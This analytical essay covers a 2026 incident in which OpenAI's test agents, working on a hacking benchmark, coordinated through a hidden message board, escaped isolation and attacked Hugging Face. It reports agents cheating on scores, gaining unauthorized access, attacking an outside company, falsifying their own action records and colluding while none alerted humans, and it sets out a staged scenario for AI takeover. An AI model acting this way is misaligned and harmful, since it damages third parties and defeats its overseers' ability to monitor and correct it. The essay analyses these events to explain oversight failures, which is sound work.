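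Most of the evidence about those weeks comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report on 26 August along with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both give dates and actions but include very little about what staff were thinking, so any explanation of why they missed the signs is partly guesswork.

### What the models did

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can attack vulnerable software. OpenAI ran many copies of each model as agents, and each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task. OpenAI left out some of the safeguards that its public products have, to see the most the models could do. An unreleased research model, trained to be unusually persistent, did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, played a smaller part.

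Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Many of the agents that got stuck looked for a way to cheat.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to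 check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not help them.

Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

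### The signs and how staff responded

The trouble began during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, which it could not access. It tried to get around the block and failed, but left a file on a shared internal service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board.

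| Date | What OpenAI's staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. | OpenAI describes no response. |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
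| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloaded the shared service and it went down. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. | They opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and closed the known weaknesses. Testing resumed on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not notice. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents, whose owner it had not identified, had attacked it. | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. |
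| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. | Staff began stopping the tests within six hours. The next day they found the link to Hugging Face. |

The last alert came from an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which agents had continued after they finished with Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI then learned about the attack on Hugging Face. The company found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because its attacker had used them. Booth reported that Hugging Face had by then gone to the police. It is unclear when OpenAI would have found out if the agents had left its systems alone after 13 July.

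The decision of 27 June is the hardest to understand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists it first among the signs the company failed to act on. The responders had investigated and found agents communicating through a channel that was not supposed to exist, so they were not relying on a rumour or a distrusted witness.

There are three obvious explanations for the missed signs. The information may not have reached the people making decisions, staff may have had an ordinary technical explanation for each sign, or the truth may have been too strange for anyone to consider.

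### Did the information reach the people deciding?

OpenAI mostly gives the first explanation. Its technical report says that on 5 July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". So the people who restarted the tests apparently did not know what one team had seen in May or what the on-call staff had learned eight days earlier. In Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor, the important reports similarly existed, but nobody had put them together.

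This is the best supported of the three explanations, although only OpenAI has vouched for it. It also reflects better on the company's leaders than on its on-call staff. Wijk and colleagues could not test it, because OpenAI's handling of the earlier incidents was outside the scope of their work.

But it explains only part of what happened. On 27 June the people who advised letting the test continue already had the information. And by 5 July responders knew of an administrator-level break-in on a service the agents were using, which was a good reason to ask what else the agents had been doing. OpenAI had kept a copy of the service's storage. Reading the messages in it would have nearly settled whether the agents were working together, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone read them before testing resumed two days later.

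Weak monitoring also limited what anyone could know. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents doing internal work on its coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that wasn't monitored by default. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

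### The ordinary explanation

Every sign before the attack had an ordinary explanation. The agents on 27 June were taking a hacking test, so it was unsurprising that a security tool reported something like hacking. The outage on 4 July looked like the result of an overloaded server with a software flaw.

The messages should have been harder to explain away, because the test gave the agents no reason to communicate. But OpenAI trains its models to work in teams on some tasks and gives them a tool for it. Someone who saw the agents exchanging notes could have thought they were just applying that normal teamwork to a test that didn't call for it.

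OpenAI's response in July fits this explanation well. OpenAI repaired the service, reported a flaw to the company that makes the software, and restarted the tests. These steps make sense for faulty software, but much less sense if the agents will keep looking for another way out. The agents found one within a day of the restart.

The employee who spoke to Booth said related incidents had "been happening for a while", and that the company tried to patch the hole each time. The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, it revealed that it had shut down a different internal model for getting out of its isolated environment. If escapes were this familiar, staff may have come to treat them as routine maintenance, as NASA did with damaged O-rings.

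This is still an inference from what people did. No published document records the on-call staff's reasons on 27 June, and a team that fully understood the danger but was short of time might have done the same. It would also help to know how many similar alerts OpenAI received that spring and what became of them. If there were hundreds and all the others were harmless, letting one test continue would look more reasonable than it does when only the signs that mattered are listed.

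### Was the truth too strange?

Nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI thought of the true explanation and rejected it as absurd. OpenAI says the wider implications of the message board "were not yet understood", and adds in its technical report that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Both statements fit equally well whether people found the idea too strange to believe or never thought of it.

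What happened after 16 July gives this explanation some support. Hugging Face had said that a group of autonomous AI agents attacked it. OpenAI had been running hacking tests with very capable agents that week, and less than two weeks earlier it had dealt with a break-in on a service those agents used. Yet when OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face, it wrote as a possible victim. Hugging Face later told OpenAI that the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers had appeared in its investigation. If OpenAI had asked on 17 July whether the agents were its own, the companies might have made the connection three days sooner.

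This may show less than it seems to. Companies routinely ask suppliers whether a breach affects them, and the people who sent the question may have known nothing about the tests. Criminals also use AI agents, so there were other suspects. The first explanation could account for what happened on these days just as well.

### What an expert investigator got wrong

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR researchers, later listed five things she had been very wrong about when the investigation started, even though she already knew then that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and she studies this kind of danger for a living.

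| | What Cotra expected | What the investigation found |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | A few agents had escaped separately, or one had started several helpers, or the test was designed for groups. | About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had made contact, and 700 joined the attack. |
| **Messages** | Reports that agents were "leaving notes" were a garbled account of something routine, or agents had occasionally come across one another's files. | The agents had several message boards, one of which carried over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. |
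| **Goal** | The agents wanted to steal the answers. | They could already produce the answers and wanted to fool the scoring program. |
| **Cooperation** | Each agent would work for itself (implied, not stated). | Some agents risked failing their own task to help the group. |
| **Concealment** | Agents would not make sophisticated attempts to hide what they had done, since nobody had seen them do so. | Agents put a lot of work into falsifying records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. |

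All five mistakes made the attack seem smaller or more ordinary than it was. The most revealing was the one about the messages, where Cotra read an accurate report and assumed it was a confused version of something familiar. Leland Harrison made much the same mistake when he took the Riegner telegram for a war rumour.

The mistake about the agents' goal is weaker evidence, because press accounts at the time usually made it too. People who list what surprised them about an extreme event will also mostly list things they underestimated. Very little was public when Cotra began, so a modest guess was reasonable. Booth noted on 24 July that outsiders did not know how long the agents had been running or whether they had worked together.

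Cotra accepted that the attack had happened but underestimated its scale, as many Americans did with the Holocaust in 1944. If an expert who knew about the attack could misread the notes this way, an engineer who saw them in June, before the attack, could easily have done so too. This makes the ordinary explanation more likely, though it isn't direct evidence of what that engineer thought.

### What was already known

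The idea that an AI agent might escape from a test predated June 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May 2026, examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly could start a small one, but that they could not make it hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially in the coming months. OpenAI took part in the study, along with Anthropic, Google and Meta.

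The report drew on 44 earlier incidents in which agents had acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where they came from:

- METR found 18 in its own tests of the companies' models.
- Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic and three from OpenAI.
- Companies in the study shared the last two anonymously.

METR scored each of the 44 incidents for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. In 25 of them, the agent did both. In five, it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. METR (2026) gives breaking out of an isolated environment and exploiting flaws to gain internet access as typical examples of overreach. OpenAI's staff saw some of this behavior in late May.

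For the list, METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and relied on the companies for most of the rest. The list therefore doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, and METR could not rule out much worse incidents that the companies had missed or kept to themselves.

Even so, these precedents make it hard to argue that the signs were too strange to take seriously. Staff could have justified stopping a test if they thought agents had got around their restrictions, which had happened many times before and which staff had observed. They didn't need to predict that hundreds of agents would attack another company together. There was no known case of that, and an engineer who had predicted it in June would have needed very good evidence.

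The same precedents may also have made staff too calm. None of the 44 agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and METR thought that routine monitoring could have caught them all. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorized access during internal use, which a researcher discovered when an e-mail from the model arrived during lunch in a park. Someone who knew of such cases had good reason to believe that agents escape, but also some reason to expect little harm. On balance, OpenAI's staff seem to have missed the signs because they were too used to them, as happened with Challenger's O-rings. There is little evidence that they found the signs unbelievable, as happened with Karski's testimony.

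### The pressure to finish the tests

Another explanation is schedule pressure rather than disbelief. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before the attack, two employees e-mailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

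This warning was plausible. It reached the right people, who seem to have understood it and decided that the schedule mattered more. The warning was about monitoring in general, so it cannot explain what the on-call staff decided on 27 June. But the decision to put the schedule first may explain why everyone had so little information, since better monitoring would probably have revealed the message board much earlier.

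Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) describes a similar pattern that began before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some employees who raised security concerns came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Those warnings were mainly about outsiders stealing the company's technology, so they are only indirect evidence about the tests.

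A tight schedule also makes a pause seem worse than it is. OpenAI had already interrupted its cybersecurity tests in early July, and extending that pause by a few days would have given staff time to read the agents' messages. After the attack, it stopped all work with the research model, delayed the training of other models and put off the release of its next one, Astra. Even a small chance of avoiding this disruption and the harm to Hugging Face would probably have justified the extra days.

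OpenAI's internal records, including any notes its on-call staff made on 27 June, may eventually show whether the staff thought the messages were harmless, did not realize the agents were supposed to be isolated, or felt they had no authority to stop the test. In August, according to Axios, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve its documents.

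## Did disclosing the Hugging Face attack change what people believed?

Hugging Face announced the attack in mid-July 2026. OpenAI admitted the following week that its models were responsible, and the detailed reports came out in late August. Some people who follow AI closely changed their minds. Others accepted the facts but argued that they did not matter, and some thought the whole story was an advertisement.

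These reactions come from people who chose to argue about AI in public, so they are a poor guide to what everyone else thought. Surveys that put the same question to similar samples before mid-July and after late August could measure the effect on the general public. Other news would still blur the result, because British government testers reported around the same time that a different company's model had attacked a real software project. An experiment that described the attack to only half the respondents would give a clearer answer.

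### Five sceptical responses

In late July, the journalist Casey Newton posted on Bluesky about the notes OpenAI's agents had left. His Platformer article *A big week for AI denialism* describes three common arguments in the replies and answers each. Newton chose which replies to quote, and he discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Two more arguments became prominent after the August reports.

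One user called the story "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Newton replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days, and ended up in a matter involving the police. The order of events is better evidence that the attack wasn't staged. Before OpenAI had acknowledged any part in the break-in, *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told users that Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement. A hoax would have required Hugging Face to mislead the police for another company's benefit. OpenAI also published facts that an advertiser would probably leave out, such as the agents gaining full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

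A weaker version of the argument, that the attack was real but OpenAI described it in a flattering way, is harder to dismiss. In its first statement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, OpenAI mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model" and predicted more such incidents as models get better at hacking. Newton doubted that any benefit from this could outweigh the harm of admitting that the model was out of control. He is probably right, but a reader can reasonably ignore OpenAI's adjectives and rely on what Hugging Face found on its own servers.

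Another user told Newton that the agents have no intentions, and that the only intent "comes from the prompt that starts the action". The strongest version of this argument is about blame. If people say the agents "wanted" to attack, they may forget who was running them. Newton agreed that developers are responsible for their models, but pointed out that they can be responsible for something they do not fully control.

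The claim about the prompt is also factually wrong. According to *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's (2026) popular account of the August reports, the instructions told each agent to use only the software flaw it had been assigned and warned that it would fail otherwise. If all the intent had come from the prompt, the agents would have followed those instructions. Whether or not the agents had intentions, Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main server clusters.

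**It only reflects the training data.** A third user wrote that the model "was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". If the agents were acting out a familiar plot, the behaviour might disappear when a task did not sound like hacking, or when developers removed the stories from the training data. Newton answered that people should worry more if science fiction can be self-fulfilling in this way.

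There is also some evidence against the idea that the hacking theme caused the cheating. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that her team had found no particular sign of this. OpenAI had also described a biology task with a missing or broken tool, in which an agent broke out of its isolated environment and cheated. This suggests that impossible tasks mattered more than the hacking theme. Nobody has tested this properly, because that would mean rerunning the experiment with other impossible tasks, and OpenAI has closed off access to the main model.

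Some commentators saw the attack as an ordinary engineering failure. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls it "a systems problem more than an alignment problem". Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their operators intend. The investor Jared Kubin said that OpenAI had let thousands of agents write to a shared drive, and that managing such permissions was basic. The economist Christian Catalini blamed competition between companies, which gives them a strong incentive to neglect security.

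Much of this is right. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, and OpenAI gave these tasks to a model it had trained to keep trying. The scoring program did not check for cheating, and nobody was watching closely. Fixing any one of these problems might have prevented the attack.

But poor security explains only how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, not why they did. Many companies have badly configured servers, but the ordinary programs on them do not try to break into other companies. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about in early July, but the agents found another way out within days. The engineering explanation and the alignment explanation can both be true, though they lead to different repairs. Cotra recommends both strengthening isolation, to fix the engineering problem, and removing the training tasks that reward cheating, to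 fix the alignment problem.

The technology writer Jon Stokes said he had expected nearly everything in the August reports, except perhaps the attempts to alter logs. On this view, a model that has learned to chase a score will cheat when it has no honest way to raise it.

Someone who really expected the attack has little reason to change their mind now that it has happened. But hindsight bias distorts people's memories of what they expected, so written forecasts are a better guide. Some specialists were surprised. Cotra was wrong about the attack in five ways even after she knew it had occurred. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research and another of the investigators, had expected cheating to become rarer but more serious. He said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* that this had roughly happened, apart from a recent increase that he did not foresee.

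Even if Stokes was right, it is hard to see why this should reassure anyone. A failure that follows predictably from how companies train their models will happen again unless they change the training.

Only the first of the five responses disputes the facts. People who gave the other four already believe the attack happened, so more proof of it is unlikely to change their minds. They would need evidence about what the attack implies, such as whether agents still break out of a well-secured test.

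### The dispute over "civilizations"

Patel's essay, published on 29 August, begins by saying that three "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell at OpenAI, and that the last took over part of the company. He compares one leading agent to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. He describes other agents as "giddy with excitement" when they discover the message board. Patel wanted to make the story easier to follow, because the two reports ran to 38 and 91 pages and had taken him three days to work through.

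The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the essay "dangerously misleading". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed and reprinted most of Seth's argument (Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*). Seth thought that describing software as if it were alive would distract people from OpenAI's lax security, lead them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls to give AI systems rights. He did not deny that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things".

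Patel defended himself in an addendum quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. He said that nobody could make sense of the agents' behaviour without ideas like intention and collaboration, and that he would call an alien species a civilization if it behaved this way. Goedecke's *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* argues, more practically, that people who treat agents as human-like will predict their behaviour better.

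The argument mixes up two kinds of human terms. Some describe what the agents were working towards, and these can lead to predictions. For example, if the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, they would have tried to fool people instead if they had read that people would check their work. Cotra thinks they quite likely would have. Other terms describe feelings, and "giddy with excitement" adds no prediction to "began posting messages".

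Seth objected to both kinds, rejecting "assumed" and "figure out" along with "giddy". He said that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". This is also misleading, because nobody programmed the agents to attack Hugging Face. The behaviour came from training, and OpenAI did not foresee it.

"Sacrifice" is a harder case because the agents used the word themselves. Some of them booby-trapped their own submissions to learn how the scoring program worked. This could ruin an agent's own result, and only the other agents could use what the trap revealed. But many of these agents had already seen an answer obtained by cheating and calculated that they would fail anyway. One reasoned that "our own utility may be already near zero" before it agreed to take part. Near the end of its run, the agent that first proposed these experiments agreed to try a riskier one, then backed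 out because it might spoil its result. "Sacrifice" is accurate as a quotation, but it suggests more consistent selflessness than the transcripts show. Describing what each agent risked takes a few more words but gives critics less to object to.

It is unclear whether Patel's style made people more likely to believe the story. The essay was extremely popular, and few of its readers would have opened a 91-page report. But popularity is weak evidence of persuasion, since many who shared it may have been worried already. The essay also gave doubters something to mock. Seth's criticism had about 685,000 views when Marcus reprinted it, and Gizmodo's headline was about AI consciousness. The critics share the blame for shifting the subject to consciousness, which has little to do with whether agents will attack another company.

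Earlier cases suggest some caution about vivid language. The report by the two men who escaped from Auschwitz was persuasive partly because it was dry, while the story of the Kuwaiti incubators was vivid and false. Haldar would have preferred the style of an air-crash investigation. A vivid account is probably better at getting people to start reading, and a plain one better at convincing doubters. Researchers could test this by giving readers the same facts in both styles and asking a few weeks later what they believed.

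### How Patel changed his mind

Patel is a useful case because he debated the danger in public before and after the August reports. In early August he interviewed Greenblatt, just after OpenAI revealed at a security conference that its agents had been leaving each other notes.

Greenblatt described how cheating in tests could eventually lead to AI systems taking control from people. His scenario goes roughly as follows:

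1. Training rewards a model for getting a high score, and sometimes cheating is the easiest way to get one.
2. Developers penalize the cheating they find. The cheating they miss still earns a reward, so the model learns to cheat where people won't notice.
3. Companies use such models, in large teams, to develop the next models. The work becomes too complicated for people to check.
4. Another AI system might report the cheating, but people cannot tell whether the report is true.
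5. Once the models are capable enough, seizing control becomes the most reliable way to secure a high score, and many of them act together.

Patel accepted that cheating could become very destructive, and he could imagine one agent hacking a company to raise its own score. But he did not see why vast numbers of separate agents would join in, an idea he compared to a "global communist uprising". He also thought smaller disasters would probably prompt society to act first. Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by 2040 at around 35% to 40%, but Patel ended the interview unconvinced that one was likely.

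The reports were directly relevant to the step Patel had doubted. Large numbers of agents had cooperated without being told to. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a person, but none did. When Patel interviewed Cotra some weeks later, he said he had underrated how similarly copies of one model would behave. If they share the same training and prompt, he said, "it's like one guy, really". He had also found such stories silly because he could not see why anyone would commit a crime to do well in a test. Now he took more seriously what a model might do after training had rewarded it so heavily for high scores.

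He did not change his mind about everything. He still thought the most dangerous stage was perhaps five to ten years away, and he worried that publicity about the attack would cause panic and bad policy. The reports were not the only cause of the change. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a review of the first interview, had already described him as realizing that events were "not conforming to the plan".

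It is safer to treat the interview as a record of what Patel doubted than as a test in which he failed to recognize the truth. Some commentators say he dismissed Greenblatt's scenario as far-fetched without knowing that parts of it had secretly happened. Greenblatt may well have known more than he said, since he was then helping to lead the investigation and could not discuss it, but he presented the scenario as reasoning about future models. The closest match to real events was the agents' secret notes, which were already public, and Patel brought them up himself before the scenario began.

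Newton also corrected his account. In July he wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. He later explained in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that they had been trying to fool the scoring program. The fuller version was stranger than the one his critics had called a marketing pitch, and it made him more worried.

Newton and Patel both read long reports for a living, so their reactions show that detailed disclosure can persuade people who are already paying attention. Newton's correspondents on Bluesky had seen much less of the evidence, and some of them might have reacted differently if they had read the full account.

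### Was the attack a successful warning shot?

Some people who work on AI policy hope that a warning shot will persuade governments to act before a catastrophe. A group of researchers who want to immediately stop the development of more powerful AI think relying on this is a bad plan. They proposed eight criteria that such an event would have to meet and applied them to possible pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure. They concluded that quite plausibly no event will ever produce an adequate response.

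The table applies their criteria to the Hugging Face attack.

| Criterion | What it requires | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has to happen. | Yes. |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent something worse. | Probably. In late August, Cotra expected agents to be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within about six months. |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression. | Mostly no. Nobody was hurt, and most people have never used Hugging Face. |
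| Sudden | It happens quickly enough that people experience it as a single moment. | Partly. The attack took two and a half days, but the facts came out over six weeks. |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them reconsider. | Yes for Patel and Cotra. No for Stokes. |
| Attribution | People see AI as the cause. | Mostly yes, because OpenAI confirmed it. Some critics still blame only the engineers. |
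| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development. | Partly. Some called for a slowdown, and others for more AI in cyberdefence. |
| Response available | Well-placed people have a suitable policy ready. | Partly. Cotra's organization, METR, was already trying out independent checks on AI companies, but it relied on their consent. |

As a warning, the Hugging Face attack was weakest at making an impression. Two earlier cyberattacks suggest how much this matters. In 2015 hackers carried out a sophisticated attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security industry remember it. In 2021 a ransom attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, led the company to stop pumping, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-east. Unlike the theft of some private code from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models,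 the Colonial attack disrupted ordinary life, even though it never touched the pipeline's controls.

The backlash was also mixed, because one effect of the attack was a campaign to make powerful models more widely available. Hugging Face had turned to Chinese models to defend itself because the safeguards on the leading American models blocked the work. Within days of OpenAI's admission, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to promote open AI tools for security. Newton saw the alliance mainly as lobbying.

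These criteria are a useful checklist, but they have not been tested on a fair list of past events, and neither have the signs of a good warning in Clarke and Eddy's book. Under these criteria, a warning shot also succeeds only if it leads to restraints on AI development. Someone who thinks the real problem was careless security could call the attack a successful warning if AI companies now isolate their tests properly.

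### Does anyone need a disaster?

Some people reply that the public does not need a warning shot. They say that concern about AI has grown for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026, without a disaster. They think most people would care if they understood the danger, so smaller events like the Hugging Face attack, along with public statements by experts, could be enough. Job losses might also turn voters against AI.

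The supporters add that the dangers politicians usually ignore until something terrible happens rarely threaten the politicians themselves, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill everyone. They argue that leaders who understood this would treat AI like the threat of war. Their main precedent is the atomic bomb, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one.

The atomic bomb is a less encouraging precedent than it first looks, because governments that understood its power raced to build it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on how to do it. Leaders who believe that AI is extremely powerful might likewise race to get it first.

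Critics of this reply also doubt that people will reason their way to concern. They argue that most such beliefs are emotional and people change them after a visceral experience, not after reading a prediction. One critic added that the experience need not be real, and suggested detailed scenarios, films or even a video game.

The reactions to the attack give each side some support. Patel changed his mind by reading two reports, without needing to see a disaster. But he had spent years on the subject and set aside three days to read them. Most people will not do that, and they may well need something that affects them directly. Fiction could help them imagine the danger, but more films about rogue AI might also make real attacks easier to dismiss. Newton's correspondent dismissed this one partly because it sounded like science fiction.

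At the end of her interview with Patel, Cotra gave another reason not to wait for a more dramatic event. She thinks this attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". The agents did very sophisticated things but made little effort to hide from people. They focused on deceiving a scoring program, and they happened to attack an outside company that noticed and told the public. More capable agents might pay attention to who is watching, stay inside their developer's systems and alter the records that investigators would need. The damage could then be much greater but less visible to anyone outside the developer.

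## Why are warnings from AI companies and their staff distrusted?

If the next serious incident stays inside a developer's own systems, the first warning will probably come from the developer or its staff, and many people would not trust it. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did (Trippenbach, Scala et al., *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025).

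### The interested witness

A company that warns of its product's power is an interested witness, meaning that it may gain if people believe it. The warning may attract investors, bring prestige or help bring in rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of this.

An AI company might warn of a danger whether or not it was real. Suppose a listener thinks a danger is 10% likely to be real, and that the company would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it were not. The warning raises the listener's estimate only to about 11%. Someone with nothing to gain might also warn 90% of the time if the danger were real, but only 9% of the time if it were not. A warning from that person would raise the estimate to about 53%.

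An AI company's motive to exaggerate is a reason to look for other evidence of the danger it warns about, but people sometimes treat that motive as evidence that the danger isn't real. A warning from a company or its staff doesn't make the danger less likely.

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the case against AI companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making. In December 1953, US cigarette executives agreed to answer the findings on smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them, and experts for Meta and YouTube were still arguing in court in March 2026 that the evidence against the companies' products was too weak. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have a new strategy of drawing attention away from present harms by talking about a future catastrophe.

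In 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination, false information and deepfakes. That March, executives including Elon Musk called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. Kayser-Bril argues that talk of the end of civilization made the existing problems look small and let the companies claim that only they could control the technology. Kayser-Bril also says Musk did something similar in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block a high-speed railway in California.

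Kayser-Bril adds that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the companies' language and praising their voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives noticed that the story worked, and doubts that they planned this in secret.

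Some of this evidence is weak. The government documents predate ChatGPT, so officials may have changed their list of risks because the technology had changed. An executive who wants every company to pause has an obvious reason not to pause alone. Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. This makes the AI companies unusual, but it could also mean that frightening people is a bad way to sell a product. Thomas Edison did publicize the dangers of alternating current in the 1880s, but he was attacking a competitor's product.

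Kayser-Bril's claim that the warnings can be convenient is better supported. In summer 2026, many companies signed a letter supporting AI models that anyone can download. Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic had not signed. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, which said it had never advocated a ban on such models. It also called for a crackdown on "distillation", in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's business whether or not it also made the world safer.

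### What companies lose by warning

Companies can also lose a lot by alarming people. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned to find and exploit old security flaws in widely used software. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the news jolted the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. A government in that role can delay a model the company wants to sell.

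The Hugging Face disclosure led to a subpoena for OpenAI, a pause in its training, and political pressure on the whole industry. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all" and urged the companies to slow down together.

These losses are evidence of honesty only if the companies expected them. A company's admission that its own agents broke into another company is much stronger evidence than a prediction that AI might one day be catastrophic, because the admission exposes the company to lawsuits, while the prediction carries little risk and may impress investors. This is true even if the company words the admission to flatter its product.

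Even a candid company decides what to reveal. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive admitting that, in the company's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### If they believe it, why do they keep building?

Many people distrust the warnings because the companies are still building the technology they warn about. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* says that when a company warns that AI could become enormously dangerous, the obvious response is to ask why the company is racing to build it. Critics conclude that the company is either hypocritical or advertising.

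A company could sincerely believe its own warning and still keep building the technology. Suppose its leaders think things will go well 80% of the time if they build it first, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping while the rival carries on would then double the risk of a bad outcome from 20% to 40%. Roger Dearnaley, who defends Anthropic's strategy, uses roughly these figures in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

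The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related argument against what he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks one is unlikely, and that if careful companies and staff quit, the careless ones will build the technology. Mowshowitz counters that people who quit and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects that Alexander's fallback plan amounts to an openly aggressive race, because in both, people who think they are the good guys build dangerous AI as fast as they can.

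Buterin's objection is a good reason to distrust the plan, but it doesn't show that the people following it are lying about the danger. A company would keep building if it believed none of its own warnings, but also if it believed them and reasoned as Dearnaley does, so continuing to build is only weak evidence of insincerity.

### What the resignations cost

People who give up something valuable, even a fortune, to issue a warning are more likely to be sincere, but they can still be mistaken.

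Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He later put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He was 75 and had been at Google for a decade, so he probably gave up little money by leaving. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) makes the same point about researchers who left Google over safety, presumably after their shares had vested. But leaving removed most of Hinton's financial reason to promote Google's products, and his warning meant saying that his life's work might be dangerous.

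Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a direct competitor. The move fits his complaint, which was about OpenAI's priorities, but it is poor evidence that he thought nobody should build such systems.

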